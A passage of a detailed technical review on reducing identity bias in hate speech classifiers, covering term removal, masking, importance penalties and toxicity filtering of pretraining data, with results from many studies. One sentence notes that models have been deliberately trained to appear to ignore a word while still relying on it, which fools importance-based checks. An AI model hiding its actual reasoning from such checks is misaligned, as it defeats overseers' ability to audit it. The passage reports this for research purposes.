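Gajewska's experiment is only loosely comparable to deleting a group from the training data. The site and the topic changed along with the target, and nobody had removed abuse of women from the general data. The test set had only 174 comments, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Two language models supplied most of the labels. An expert settled their disagreements, but agreed with the better model on only 79% of a separate sample of 100 comments.

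Wars and other events can quickly create new targets of hate speech. Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, collected about a million tweets on the war in Ukraine to study hate against Slavic people. An existing hate speech classifier flagged 6% of them. They then ran a second classifier, trained on ToxiGen, on 20,000 of the tweets, half of them flagged, before and after masking the grammatical subject. Masking changed the classification of 7% of the tweets, compared with 33% of ToxiGen's own texts about Latino people and 35% of those about people with mental disabilities.

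They suggest that the second classifier had learned too little about Slavic people for words about them to affect its verdict. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The two comparison groups had some of the largest changes among ToxiGen's 13 groups, and the subject of a tweet about the war may be "I" or "the West" rather than a people. Masking also turned far more verdicts from harmless to hateful than the other way round, which would be surprising if the names had been triggering the hateful verdicts. No one has labelled the tweets by hand, so how much hate either classifier missed is unknown.

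### Whether more examples of a group help

Training datasets often contain few examples about some groups, and complete absence is the extreme case. Zhang and colleagues report that the three most frequent groups in HateXplain account for 44% of the labelled texts, while the ten rarest together account for less than 3%. If a lack of examples causes classifiers to miss abuse, they should also do worse on groups with few examples.

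In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on a dataset labeled by target group and measured its accuracy on each group. They also counted how many of the most frequent words in texts against a group were also frequent in the rest of the data.

| Group | Training texts | Word overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,652 | 65% | 73% |
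| Black people | 1,580 | 79% | 81% |
| Immigrants | 545 | 58% | 66% |
| South Asian people | 274 | 51% | 86% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 45% | 41% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 47% | 74% |

When Shah and colleagues trained on more texts about Black people, accuracy on that group rose. Across the 15 groups they list, however, the number of training texts is only weakly related to accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.36. Black women and East Asian people had the same number of training texts and almost the same word overlap, yet their results differed by 33 points. Some of this may be chance, since a group needed only 25 test texts to be included.

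The result for Black women was poor even though the dataset had plenty of texts about Black people and about women. Training a classifier on abuse of two groups evidently doesn't always enable it to detect abuse of people who belong to both.

Training on abuse of other groups can still help a classifier detect abuse of a particular group. Zhang and colleagues report that training on all 34 of their groups worked better for poorly detected groups than training on one of those groups alone. The full training set was much larger than any single group's share, but they also report that covering more groups helped beyond the effect of having more data.

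## Removing or masking the identity words while keeping the texts

A developer can hide a group's name in comments instead of deleting the comments. The classifier still trains on the insults, quotations and ordinary remarks around the name, and the training set keeps its size and base rate. How much the classifier learns from this surrounding text depends on whether the developer cuts the name out or replaces it with a placeholder, and on whether the developer does the same to the new texts that the classifier scores.

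### Where the evidence goes

The table shows how much these choices matter in the invented set of 20,000 comments, 1,000 of which mention the group. It gives the scores that the small logistic regression would assign to comments about the group.

| Treatment | Score with hostile words | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 18% |
| Placeholder in training texts and new texts | 56% | 18% |
| Placeholder in training texts only | 90% | 1% |
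| Term cut from training texts and new texts | 84% | 2% |
| Every comment about the group deleted | 90% | 1% |

A placeholder used both in training and in use is a new name for the group, so the model learns the same weights b and d for it. If several groups share the placeholder, the model learns an average over them. If the placeholder appears only in training, b and d belong to a symbol that never appears again, and the group's real name has no learned weights, just as after deletion. Cutting the term out makes the model fit the 1,000 comments together with the other 19,000, which largely determine the scores.

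The best argument for hiding identity words rather than deleting the texts is that real classifiers can use much more than hostile words. A reply that traces a slander to medieval stereotypes still contains that explanation after the word "Jews" is removed, and a classifier could learn that such wording marks a rebuttal. Phrases such as "born greedy" are harder to classify because, without the name, the classifier can't tell whether they describe Jews or dogs.

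### Removing 25 words from Gab posts

In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues tried term removal on the posts from Gab and Stormfront. They first trained a logistic regression on the Gab posts and picked 25 group words, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", from the words that most strongly predicted hate. They then removed these words from the training and test texts before fine-tuning BERT. For Stormfront they removed only ten of the words. The table gives average percentages over ten training runs, with standard deviations. The last column is the share of New York Times articles that the classifier correctly classified as not hateful.

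| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | New York Times accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, original | 69.9 ± 1.7 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Gab, words removed | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Stormfront, original | 57.8 ± 3.9 | 54.4 ± 8.1 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Stormfront, words removed | 53.2 ± 4.3 | 57.0 ± 5.7 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |

Recall on Gab varied by about 7 points from run to run, as much as the drop, but averages over ten runs are steadier. F1 fell by about three times its standard error and recall by about twice, so the loss is probably real. The changes in F1 and New York Times accuracy for Stormfront are small enough to be chance. The Stormfront classifier already left 92% of the articles unflagged, so removal could prevent few false positives.

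The Gab classifier improved only on the news articles, where it wrongly flagged about 1,500 fewer of the 12,500 after removal. Judging by its precision and recall on the Gab test posts, it wrongly flagged about 107 of the 1,214 harmless ones both before and after removal, but missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful ones afterwards. A site whose users write like Gab's would therefore have lost recall and gained nothing, though the trade-off might have been worthwhile for a newspaper's comment section.

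The tradeoff was larger for the word-count classifier, whose F1 on Gab fell from 59.6 to 53.4 while its accuracy on the articles rose from 75.6% to 89.7%. When Kennedy and colleagues removed random subsets of the 25 words, classifiers with fewer false positives on the articles also detected hate on Gab less well.

### Penalising the importance of a word

As an alternative, Kennedy and colleagues left the words in place and changed the training objective. They added a penalty that grows with the influence of identity terms on the score:

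total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the identity terms in a text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The importance φ(w) is the context-averaged measure of influence they had used to rank the words in their Gab classifier. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it masks the word only in the given sentence.

Averaging over contexts lets the word keep affecting the score in individual contexts. In the small logistic regression, mentioning the word changes the log-odds by b in a comment without hostile words and by b + d in a comment with them. If a share q of the contexts contains hostile words, the average change is b + dq. Training can bring that average to zero while b and d both stay large, so the word can still raise the score in one context and lower it in the other. The version that takes less computation discourages any influence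 in either context.

The results on Gab fit this account.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | New York Times accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words removed | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Penalty in the sentence at hand, α = 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Penalty averaged over contexts, α = 0.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
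| Penalty averaged over contexts, α = 1 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

Removal is most fairly compared with the averaged penalty at α = 1, because both let through about 90% of the articles. The penalised classifier caught 69% of the hateful posts, compared with 60% after removal, and its F1 was 3 points higher. The weaker penalty kept F1 at or above the untreated classifier's but prevented fewer than half as many false positives. On Stormfront, the averaged penalty left F1 at about 55 and raised accuracy on the articles from 92% to 94–95%.

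The penalty also moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in a ranking of words by average influence, while "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" rose into the top twenty. The latter three can describe people as a disease or waste, which is useful evidence of hate against many groups, including those that are rare in the training data.

A more recent test supports the penalty, at least as a way of narrowing gaps between groups. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments with penalties based on several measures of importance, choosing α by balancing accuracy against fairness on a validation set. The penalties consistently narrowed the differences in miss rates between Black and white people, between women and men, and between Christians, Muslims and Jews. Most of them reduced accuracy little or not at all. But a classifier can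 also narrow such a gap by missing more abuse of the group it used to protect best, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether that happened.

A more basic objection to penalising importance is that a network could learn to appear to ignore a word while still relying on it. Earlier researchers have deliberately trained models to do this. Wang and colleagues checked whether measures of importance could still pick out biased predictions after the penalty was applied. Measures based on attention, which records how strongly the network links one word to another, became much less reliable, but masking a word and checking how the score changed still worked. Even so, no measure of importance reliably identified the fairest of several models, so a developer would do better to compare the models' predictions directly.

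### Removal and masking on four platforms

The Gab experiment did not show whether replacing identity words with a placeholder works better than deleting them, or whether the tradeoff is similar on other platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront and tested each classifier on all four. They ranked words and word fragments by their pointwise mutual information with the hateful label, averaged the rankings across platforms, and had two annotators sort the top 200. The annotators agreed on 40 harmless identity terms, including "jews", "women", "muslim" and "gay".

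The treatment applied only to the training data, so the test posts still contained the real identity terms. F1 in the table is the average over the hateful and non-hateful classes. The false positive rate covers only posts that contain one of the identity terms. All figures are percentages.

| Treatment of training data | F1, same platform | False positive rate, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positive rate, other platforms |
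|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 17.4 | 64.0 | 23.6 |
| Identity terms removed | 72.0 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Identity terms masked | 72.3 | 9.1 | 62.0 | 11.8 |
| Other misleading words removed | 72.7 | 18.0 | 63.9 | 25.6 |
| Only the most ambiguous third of posts kept | 71.5 | 18.5 | 62.9 | 26.0 |

Masking roughly halved the false positive rate and lowered F1 by one or two points. Removal lowered F1 by about as much but reduced the false positive rate only about half as much. The fourth row is a control. The annotators had also marked words such as "people", "country" and "yeah", whose correlation with hate in these datasets is spurious. Removing these words didn't reduce false positives on posts about groups, so cutting just any word that correlates with hate doesn't produce the benefit.

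Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when an identity word is removed, its influence shifts to the neighbouring words, whereas a placeholder takes on that influence itself. The small regression behaves similarly. If most training posts with the placeholder are hateful, the classifier learns to treat the placeholder as a sign of hate. The placeholder never occurs in test posts, so it can't cause false positives, but the classifier also loses a clue that helped it catch hateful posts. The study gives no separate recall figures, but when F1 falls along with false positives, the most likely cause is that the classifier misses more hateful posts.

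Results differ greatly between platforms, which the averages do not show. For a classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront, removing the identity words lowered F1 from 69.6 to 63.0. The false positive rate fell only from 16.4% to 14.5%, a difference well within the variation between the three training runs. Masking lowered F1 nearly as much, to 63.5, but reduced the false positive rate to 6.6%. Naming Jews or Black people on a white supremacist forum is a fairly good sign of hate, which may be why hiding the names lowered F1 so much.

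In nine of the 12 pairs of different platforms, removing the identity words brought the usual trade-off of fewer false positives and a lower F1. Removal improved both measures when the classifier was trained on Gab and tested on Reddit. Both worsened from Stormfront to Reddit, where F1 fell from 60.2 to 58.6 and the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 20.1%. The rise in false positives is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so it may be chance, but removal showed no benefit to offset the lower F1. From Stormfront to Twitter, F1 and the false positive rate both rose slightly. Masking lowered the false positive rate in all 12 pairs and F1 in 11 of them.

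The last row of the table shows the results of selecting training posts without regard to identity. Ramponi and Tonelli recorded how much the classifier's score for each post fluctuated from one pass through the training data to the next, then trained a new classifier on only the third of posts with the largest fluctuations. This method had improved performance on unfamiliar data in other language tasks, but here it made all four averages worse and raised the Twitter classifier's false positive rate on Stormfront from 40% to 53%. Keeping a quarter or a half of the posts instead gave mixed results. Other ways of choosing which examples to drop have worked better.

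### Words that give the group away

Hiding an identity word does little if the rest of the text reveals it. After "gay" is removed, a comment may still contain proxies for it, such as "lesbian", "homophobia" or "same-gender". A pretrained model like BERT is well suited to using these proxies because it was trained largely to predict hidden words from the surrounding text.

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, therefore masked the proxies as well. They worked with the Wikipedia comments and a list of 50 identity terms. To find the proxies, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each identity term, scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

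normalised PMI = log [ P(word and term) / (P(word) × P(term)) ] / −log P(word and term)

A value of 1 means that the word and the term never occur without each other. The method masks every word whose value with at least one of the 50 terms reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose based on accuracy on a validation set.

They tested the classifiers on 89,000 template sentences. The first two columns of figures show their results averaged across identity terms and five training runs. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that half of the sentences for each term are toxic, as in the earlier template set by Dixon and colleagues.

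| What the training comments had masked | False positive rate | Accuracy | Implied share of abuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 91.8% | 9% |
| Identity terms | 7.7% | 91.6% | 9% |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.8% | 93.3% | 12% |
| 30% of all words, at random | 7.7% | 92.2% | 8% |

Masking only the identity terms had almost no effect. Masking both the identity terms and their proxies cut the false positive rate by three quarters, and the comparison with random masking shows that the choice of words matters. Accuracy rose, but the classifier seems to have missed somewhat more abuse.

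The trade-off is clearer on real Wikipedia comments. For groups with at least ten comments in the test set, masking terms and proxies lowered the average false positive rate from 3.6% to 1.7%, but average accuracy also fell, from 90.7% to 89.8%. Because there were fewer false positives, accuracy could fall only if the classifier missed more abuse. Masking the terms alone again made little difference, lowering the false positive rate only to 3.4%.

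The treatment changed results most for "gay" and "homosexual". Without it, BERT flagged practically every harmless template sentence containing either word. With it, BERT flagged about 30% of those containing "homosexual". For "gay", Panda and colleagues give 38% in their text but about 18% in a figure caption. They also report 83% accuracy on sentences containing "gay". If half of those sentences are toxic, a false positive rate of 38% would limit accuracy to 81% even if the classifier caught every toxic one, so the 18% figure fits better. On the same assumption, a rate of 18% would mean that the classifier missed about 16% of the toxic sentences.

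These templates exaggerate the practical problem because they offer so little context that one word can easily decide the score. In real comments, the untreated classifier wrongly flagged only 8.2% of the harmless ones containing "homosexual", and treatment reduced this to 3.5%.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from hiding the group. The top-ranking words for "gay" include "sucks", "die" and "racist", which often accompany abuse of gay people but don't reveal that a comment is about them. Masking these words everywhere removes ordinary signs of hostility from the training data, and that alone could make a classifier flag fewer comments. A useful control would mask equally toxic words that rarely occur near an identity term.

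Panda and colleagues tried a narrower version, which masked the words most closely associated with an identity term only in comments that also contained that term. It lowered the average false positive rate to 3.8% but didn't solve the problem for "gay" and "homosexual". Perhaps the classifier had learned to link the associated words with abuse from comments that contained neither term.

Plain masking failed here, although it halved false positives in the results from the four platforms. The difference may depend more on the data than on the choice of placeholder. Ramponi and Tonelli reserved a special symbol, while Panda and colleagues used the one that marks missing words for BERT to guess in pretraining. Panda and colleagues also tried an underscore and found no significant difference. Hateful posts on Gab and Stormfront name groups constantly, so fine-tuning on them probably creates much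 of the bias, and masking can prevent that. Only about one Wikipedia comment in 200 contains "gay", and the model may have learned to associate the word with toxicity before it was fine-tuned on these comments.

### What pretraining supplies

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments and trained the same network from random starting weights. For each of the 50 identity terms, they compared the false positive rate on comments containing the term with the overall rate. They then removed mentions of the terms, retrained both models, and checked whether the same terms still had the highest false positive rates.

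In the pretrained model, removing mentions of identity terms from the training data left the pattern of bias across those terms largely unchanged. The correlation between the terms' bias before and after removal was 0.93, and it was 0.99 when only toxic mentions were removed. Without pretraining, removing every mention reduced the correlation to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the average bias also fell to about zero. A few remaining mentions of a word such as "gay" were enough to restore the pattern.

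Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had picked up the pejorative use of "gay" from the web. Their fine-tuned model rated the word as toxic even when it appeared alone. In terms of the small regression, pretraining had already made b positive, and fine-tuning could not correct it because the word was hidden.

Training without pretraining isn't a practical remedy, however. The untreated network that started from random weights reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 94% for RoBERTa. Flagging nothing would have scored about 90%, since about nine in ten of these comments are harmless. The correlations show only that the same terms remained the worst affected, and every term's false positive rate could still have fallen in proportion. In fact, a regression in the same study associates 10% fewer mentions of a term with a 7.2% lower false positive rate in the pretrained model.

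It is also somewhat unclear what the researchers removed. In their list of methods, they describe removing whole comments that mention a term, which would be example deletion. But in their results they refer to scrubbing mentions, and Panda and colleagues, three of whom worked on both studies, describe it as removing identity terms from the data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiment with BERT and found the same pattern. Their description of the method also refers to whole comments.

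If these studies deleted whole comments, their results are hard to reconcile with Bikkanur and Zorian's experiment on Civil Comments, in which deletion made BERT rank harmless comments about all five groups lower. The datasets could explain the difference, since Civil Comments contains far more discussion of these groups for a model to learn from during fine-tuning. Either way, the finding that pretrained models kept their bias is weaker evidence about term removal than the experiments that clearly kept the texts.

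Baksi and colleagues also found evidence that proxies matter in a different task, predicting people's occupations from online biographies. Removing "he" and "she" had not been enough to make predictions equally accurate for men and women. When they also removed the 75 words closest to those pronouns in BERT's embeddings, the gap shrank in every occupation.

A developer can hide identity words in new texts as well as in the training data, as Kennedy and colleagues did, so that associations learned in pretraining can't directly affect the classifier's output. The classifier can still react to proxies for those words. This method also requires a complete list of terms, and the list will match harmless uses of words such as "black" and "white" but miss misspellings.

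The removal and masking experiments all used BERT, released in 2018, or RoBERTa, released in 2019. Wang and colleagues included models from 2024 and 2025, but they tested penalties and prompts rather than term removal. A larger model would probably be better at guessing the missing group from the rest of a comment, which would make hiding the name less effective. It might also benefit less from removal. The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 already flagged harmless sentences at nearly the same rate whichever group the sentences named, so removing the names would risk lowering their recall for a small reduction in false positives.

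## Filtering the text on which language models are pretrained

Steed and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa had learned the pejorative use of "gay" from the web before fine-tuning. A developer can intervene at that stage by filtering the pretraining text. The usual filters screen for toxic documents and have no rule about identity.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, without any abuse labels. Filtering the text therefore changes which words the model predicts will appear together, rather than directly teaching it that a group's name is harmless or abusive. A classifier fine-tuned from that model starts with these learned associations.

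### How a toxicity filter removes neutral text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) divides the common filters into lists of banned websites, lists of banned words, and classifiers. Website lists mostly target pornography, but Arnett and colleagues note that blocking pornographic content also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

The best-known word list belongs to C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on the list. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list began as a way to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggested completions. It includes "porn" and "sex" as well as slurs against gay and Black people. The rule can therefore remove a sex education page or a news report that quotes a slur, as well as a page of harassment. Arnett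 and colleagues found many uses of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, all referring to female dogs or other animals.

A classifier can take context into account, but most of the documents it removes can still be neutral because abuse is rare. If 2% of 10,000 documents about a group are abusive, a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate removes 160 abusive documents and 490 neutral ones, leaving 9,310 neutral documents but only 40 abusive ones for the language model to learn from.

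A stricter threshold removes far more neutral text. If recall rises to 95% and the false positive rate to 40%, the filter removes 3,920 neutral documents and catches 30 more abusive ones. The loss is greatest for groups whose harmless text the classifier gives too high an abuse score.

### What current filters take out

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters of the kinds the reports describe. They ran the filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, each with about 103,000 English pages. To compare groups, they identified named people in the text and looked up each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

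| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Hate classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
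| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first five filters, which are meant to catch harmful text, all removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men of the same origin. Origin had no consistent effect. The C4 list removed mentions of post-colonial people less often than mentions of Western people of the same gender, while the slur list removed them more often.

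Some of the gender gap arises because the filters removed what they were meant to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Other removals were mistakes. The five slur-list entries with the most matches included "married to" and "of white".

The last two filters try to select high-quality text by keeping pages that resemble a trusted source. They removed far more text than the other filters, and more of what they removed was about men, but they are poor at removing abuse. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful.

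This study counts named people, so it doesn't show how often the filters remove sentences about groups such as "Muslims" or "gay people". In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) added words for gender identities and nationalities. They compared groups within a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Within this set, the C4 list had flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The slur list had flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks vocabulary aimed at transgender people.

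These percentages are shares of the sentences that the filters flagged, so they show which filter is responsible for removing text about transgender people but not how much of that text is lost. If the filters flagged 10 of 1,000 sentences about a group, and the C4 list accounted for 8 of the 10, the audit would report a rate of 80% for that list even though 99% of the sentences passed all four filters.

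Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences from the audit and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One example was a review that called two queer characters the most compelling in the story. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably have kept a smaller share of ordinary flagged text.

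### Higher loss on text about minorities

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering affects the language model itself. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then calculated the model's loss on new documents. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each next token.

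| Documents removed | C4 kept | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest filter hardly changed the loss on harmless documents but raised it by 0.54 on the most toxic ones. That increase corresponds to a drop of about 42% in the typical probability of the correct next piece of text. The strictest filter lowered this probability by 59% on toxic documents and 16% on harmless ones.

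Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering raised the loss more on ordinary text about minorities, which may matter even to a developer who is happy to lose the ability to predict abuse. They used Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the sentences about ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans were the easiest to predict before filtering, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised their loss the most.

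Filtering also widened the gap in loss between dialects. Before filtering, loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (5.53) than on tweets in the English typical of white users (4.77). African American English makes up only 0.07% of C4, and filtering probably removed a larger share of it, since Perspective scored 28% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15% of the others.

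These thresholds are much lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues recommend for content moderation. A filter that removes everything above 0.05 discards many documents that are almost certainly harmless according to their Perspective scores. A filter with a higher threshold should remove less of the neutral text about minorities.

Small differences in loss can also hide serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a system that filters a model's output. If the system accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n pieces can increase by at most:

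increase in loss per piece ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If a system discards 99% of the texts it generates about women (ε = 0.01) and each text is 100 tokens long, its loss on such texts rises by at most 0.046, even though it rarely produces them. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap is only weak evidence that there is none. The proof doesn't cover filtered training data, but Welbl and colleagues advise the same caution there.

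Loss is also only indirectly related to classification. A model could predict sentences about Hispanic Americans less well and still detect abuse of them. As a more direct test, Welbl and colleagues trained a simple toxicity classifier on the internal features of each model. Its F1 was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. They don't report F1 by group, so it is unknown whether the classifier got worse on text about the groups with the largest increases in loss.

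### Abuse detection after filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) report the most thorough test of detection in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, source, quality or toxicity of the text. For the toxicity experiments, they started from C4 without its word-list filter and removed documents whose toxicity score from Perspective was above one of five thresholds. For one further model, they removed the least toxic documents instead, and for another, they applied the C4 word list.

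The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive remarks and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen contains veiled statements about minority groups. DynaHate consists of several rounds of hate speech written to be hard for classifiers, and they tested on the third and fourth rounds. The table gives the AUC as a percentage.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Mean change |
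|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
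| Any word on the C4 list | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |

The last column averages the relative changes on the four tests. In absolute terms, the strictest filter lowered the mean AUC by about 4.6 points, from 88.9 to 84.3.

The word list did about as much damage as the Perspective filter that removed a similar amount of text. The list removed 21% of C4, far more than the 2% to 4% of mentions removed in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study. This is probably because they counted single sentences, while one listed word is enough to remove a whole page.

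Most of the drop in scores under the strictest filter is in the two DynaHate columns. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset separately, so both columns seem to come from the same fine-tuned model, and one unlucky run could have lowered both. The drop was also smaller on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and academic papers. The same threshold removed about as much text there, but the fourth-round score fell only from 84.1 to 81.3 and the mean change was −2.7%.

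On ToxiGen, the test most directly about minorities, even the strictest filter lowered the AUC by only 0.9 points on either collection. This result weakens the 5.2% figure as evidence about identity. Fine-tuning on ToxiGen's many labelled examples of veiled abuse may have made up for most of what the filter removed.

### Whether less data explains the drop

Filtering makes the corpus smaller, and models usually learn less from a smaller corpus. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, but the models trained on filtered text had fewer distinct documents to learn from.

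Experiments with a quality filter show that a smaller corpus need not worsen detection. The filter keeps documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest version kept 46% of C4, yet it raised the mean detection score by 1.8%.

This comparison is not entirely neutral, because quality filters tend to leave toxic text in place. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents scored higher on quality than other documents. Books partly explain this, because they are well edited but often contain profanity and sexual scenes. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, quality filters also kept a larger share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall. The quality filter may therefore have increased the proportion of toxic text, which could itself have improved detection. Removing the same amount of text at random would be a cleaner test.

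The Pile experiments provide another check. Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time and repeated the detection tests.

| Source removed from the Pile | Share of text removed | Mean change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical articles | 15% | −0.2% |
| Books | 7% | −1.3% |
| Pages shared on Reddit | 7% | −1.5% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −1.9% |

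The kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Removing books did more harm than removing nearly three times as much code. Books and web pages have the most toxic text, but they are also the most varied sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of variety.

A more serious possibility is that the filtered models became slightly worse at everything. On C4, removing documents with scores above 0.5 lowered question-answering performance by 2.0% and detection performance by about the same amount, 1.8%. Only the strictest filter hurt detection noticeably more than question answering, by 5.2% compared with 2.7%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task use different measures, but it gives little reason to think the milder filters harmed abuse detection in particular.

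The smaller differences may also be due to chance, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. Two of their tables give different scores for the unfiltered C4 model, at 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames and 89.0 and 87.4 on the third round of DynaHate. Removing the least toxic text appears to raise the Social Bias Frames score by two points, but this gain almost disappears when measured against 93.1 instead of 91.2. The unfiltered model's average over all four tests differs less, at 88.9 in one table and 88.8 in the other.

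On both C4 and the Pile, each stricter threshold gave a lower mean AUC than the one before. This is the strongest evidence that filtering by toxicity reduces detection. If filtering had no effect and each model's score varied independently, five results would fall in that order once in 120 times, and on both collections once in 14,400. The effect is therefore very probably real, although it is small at moderate thresholds. The threshold of 0.9, which removed about as much text as the Apertus filter, lowered the mean AUC by 0.8 points.

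These results don't measure the effect of removing text about a particular group. The filter selected documents by toxicity, and Longpre and colleagues did not count how many of the removed documents mentioned each group or measure how well the models detected abuse of each group. The models trained on the filtered text may have lost knowledge of insults, threats and sexual language in general. Testing whether they also lost knowledge of Muslims or gay people would require scoring the same models separately for each group.

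### Adding toxic text on purpose

If removing toxic text harms detection, adding some should improve it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They kept C4 constant at about 20 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and added 4chan posts, raising their share of the mixture to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two copies of a model with about a billion parameters on each mixture.

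Their reasoning starts from limited space inside a network. A language model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts must overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, Li and colleagues define entanglement as the greatest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average for the others. If the same holds for toxicity, a model that rarely encounters toxic text will confuse toxicity with other concepts.

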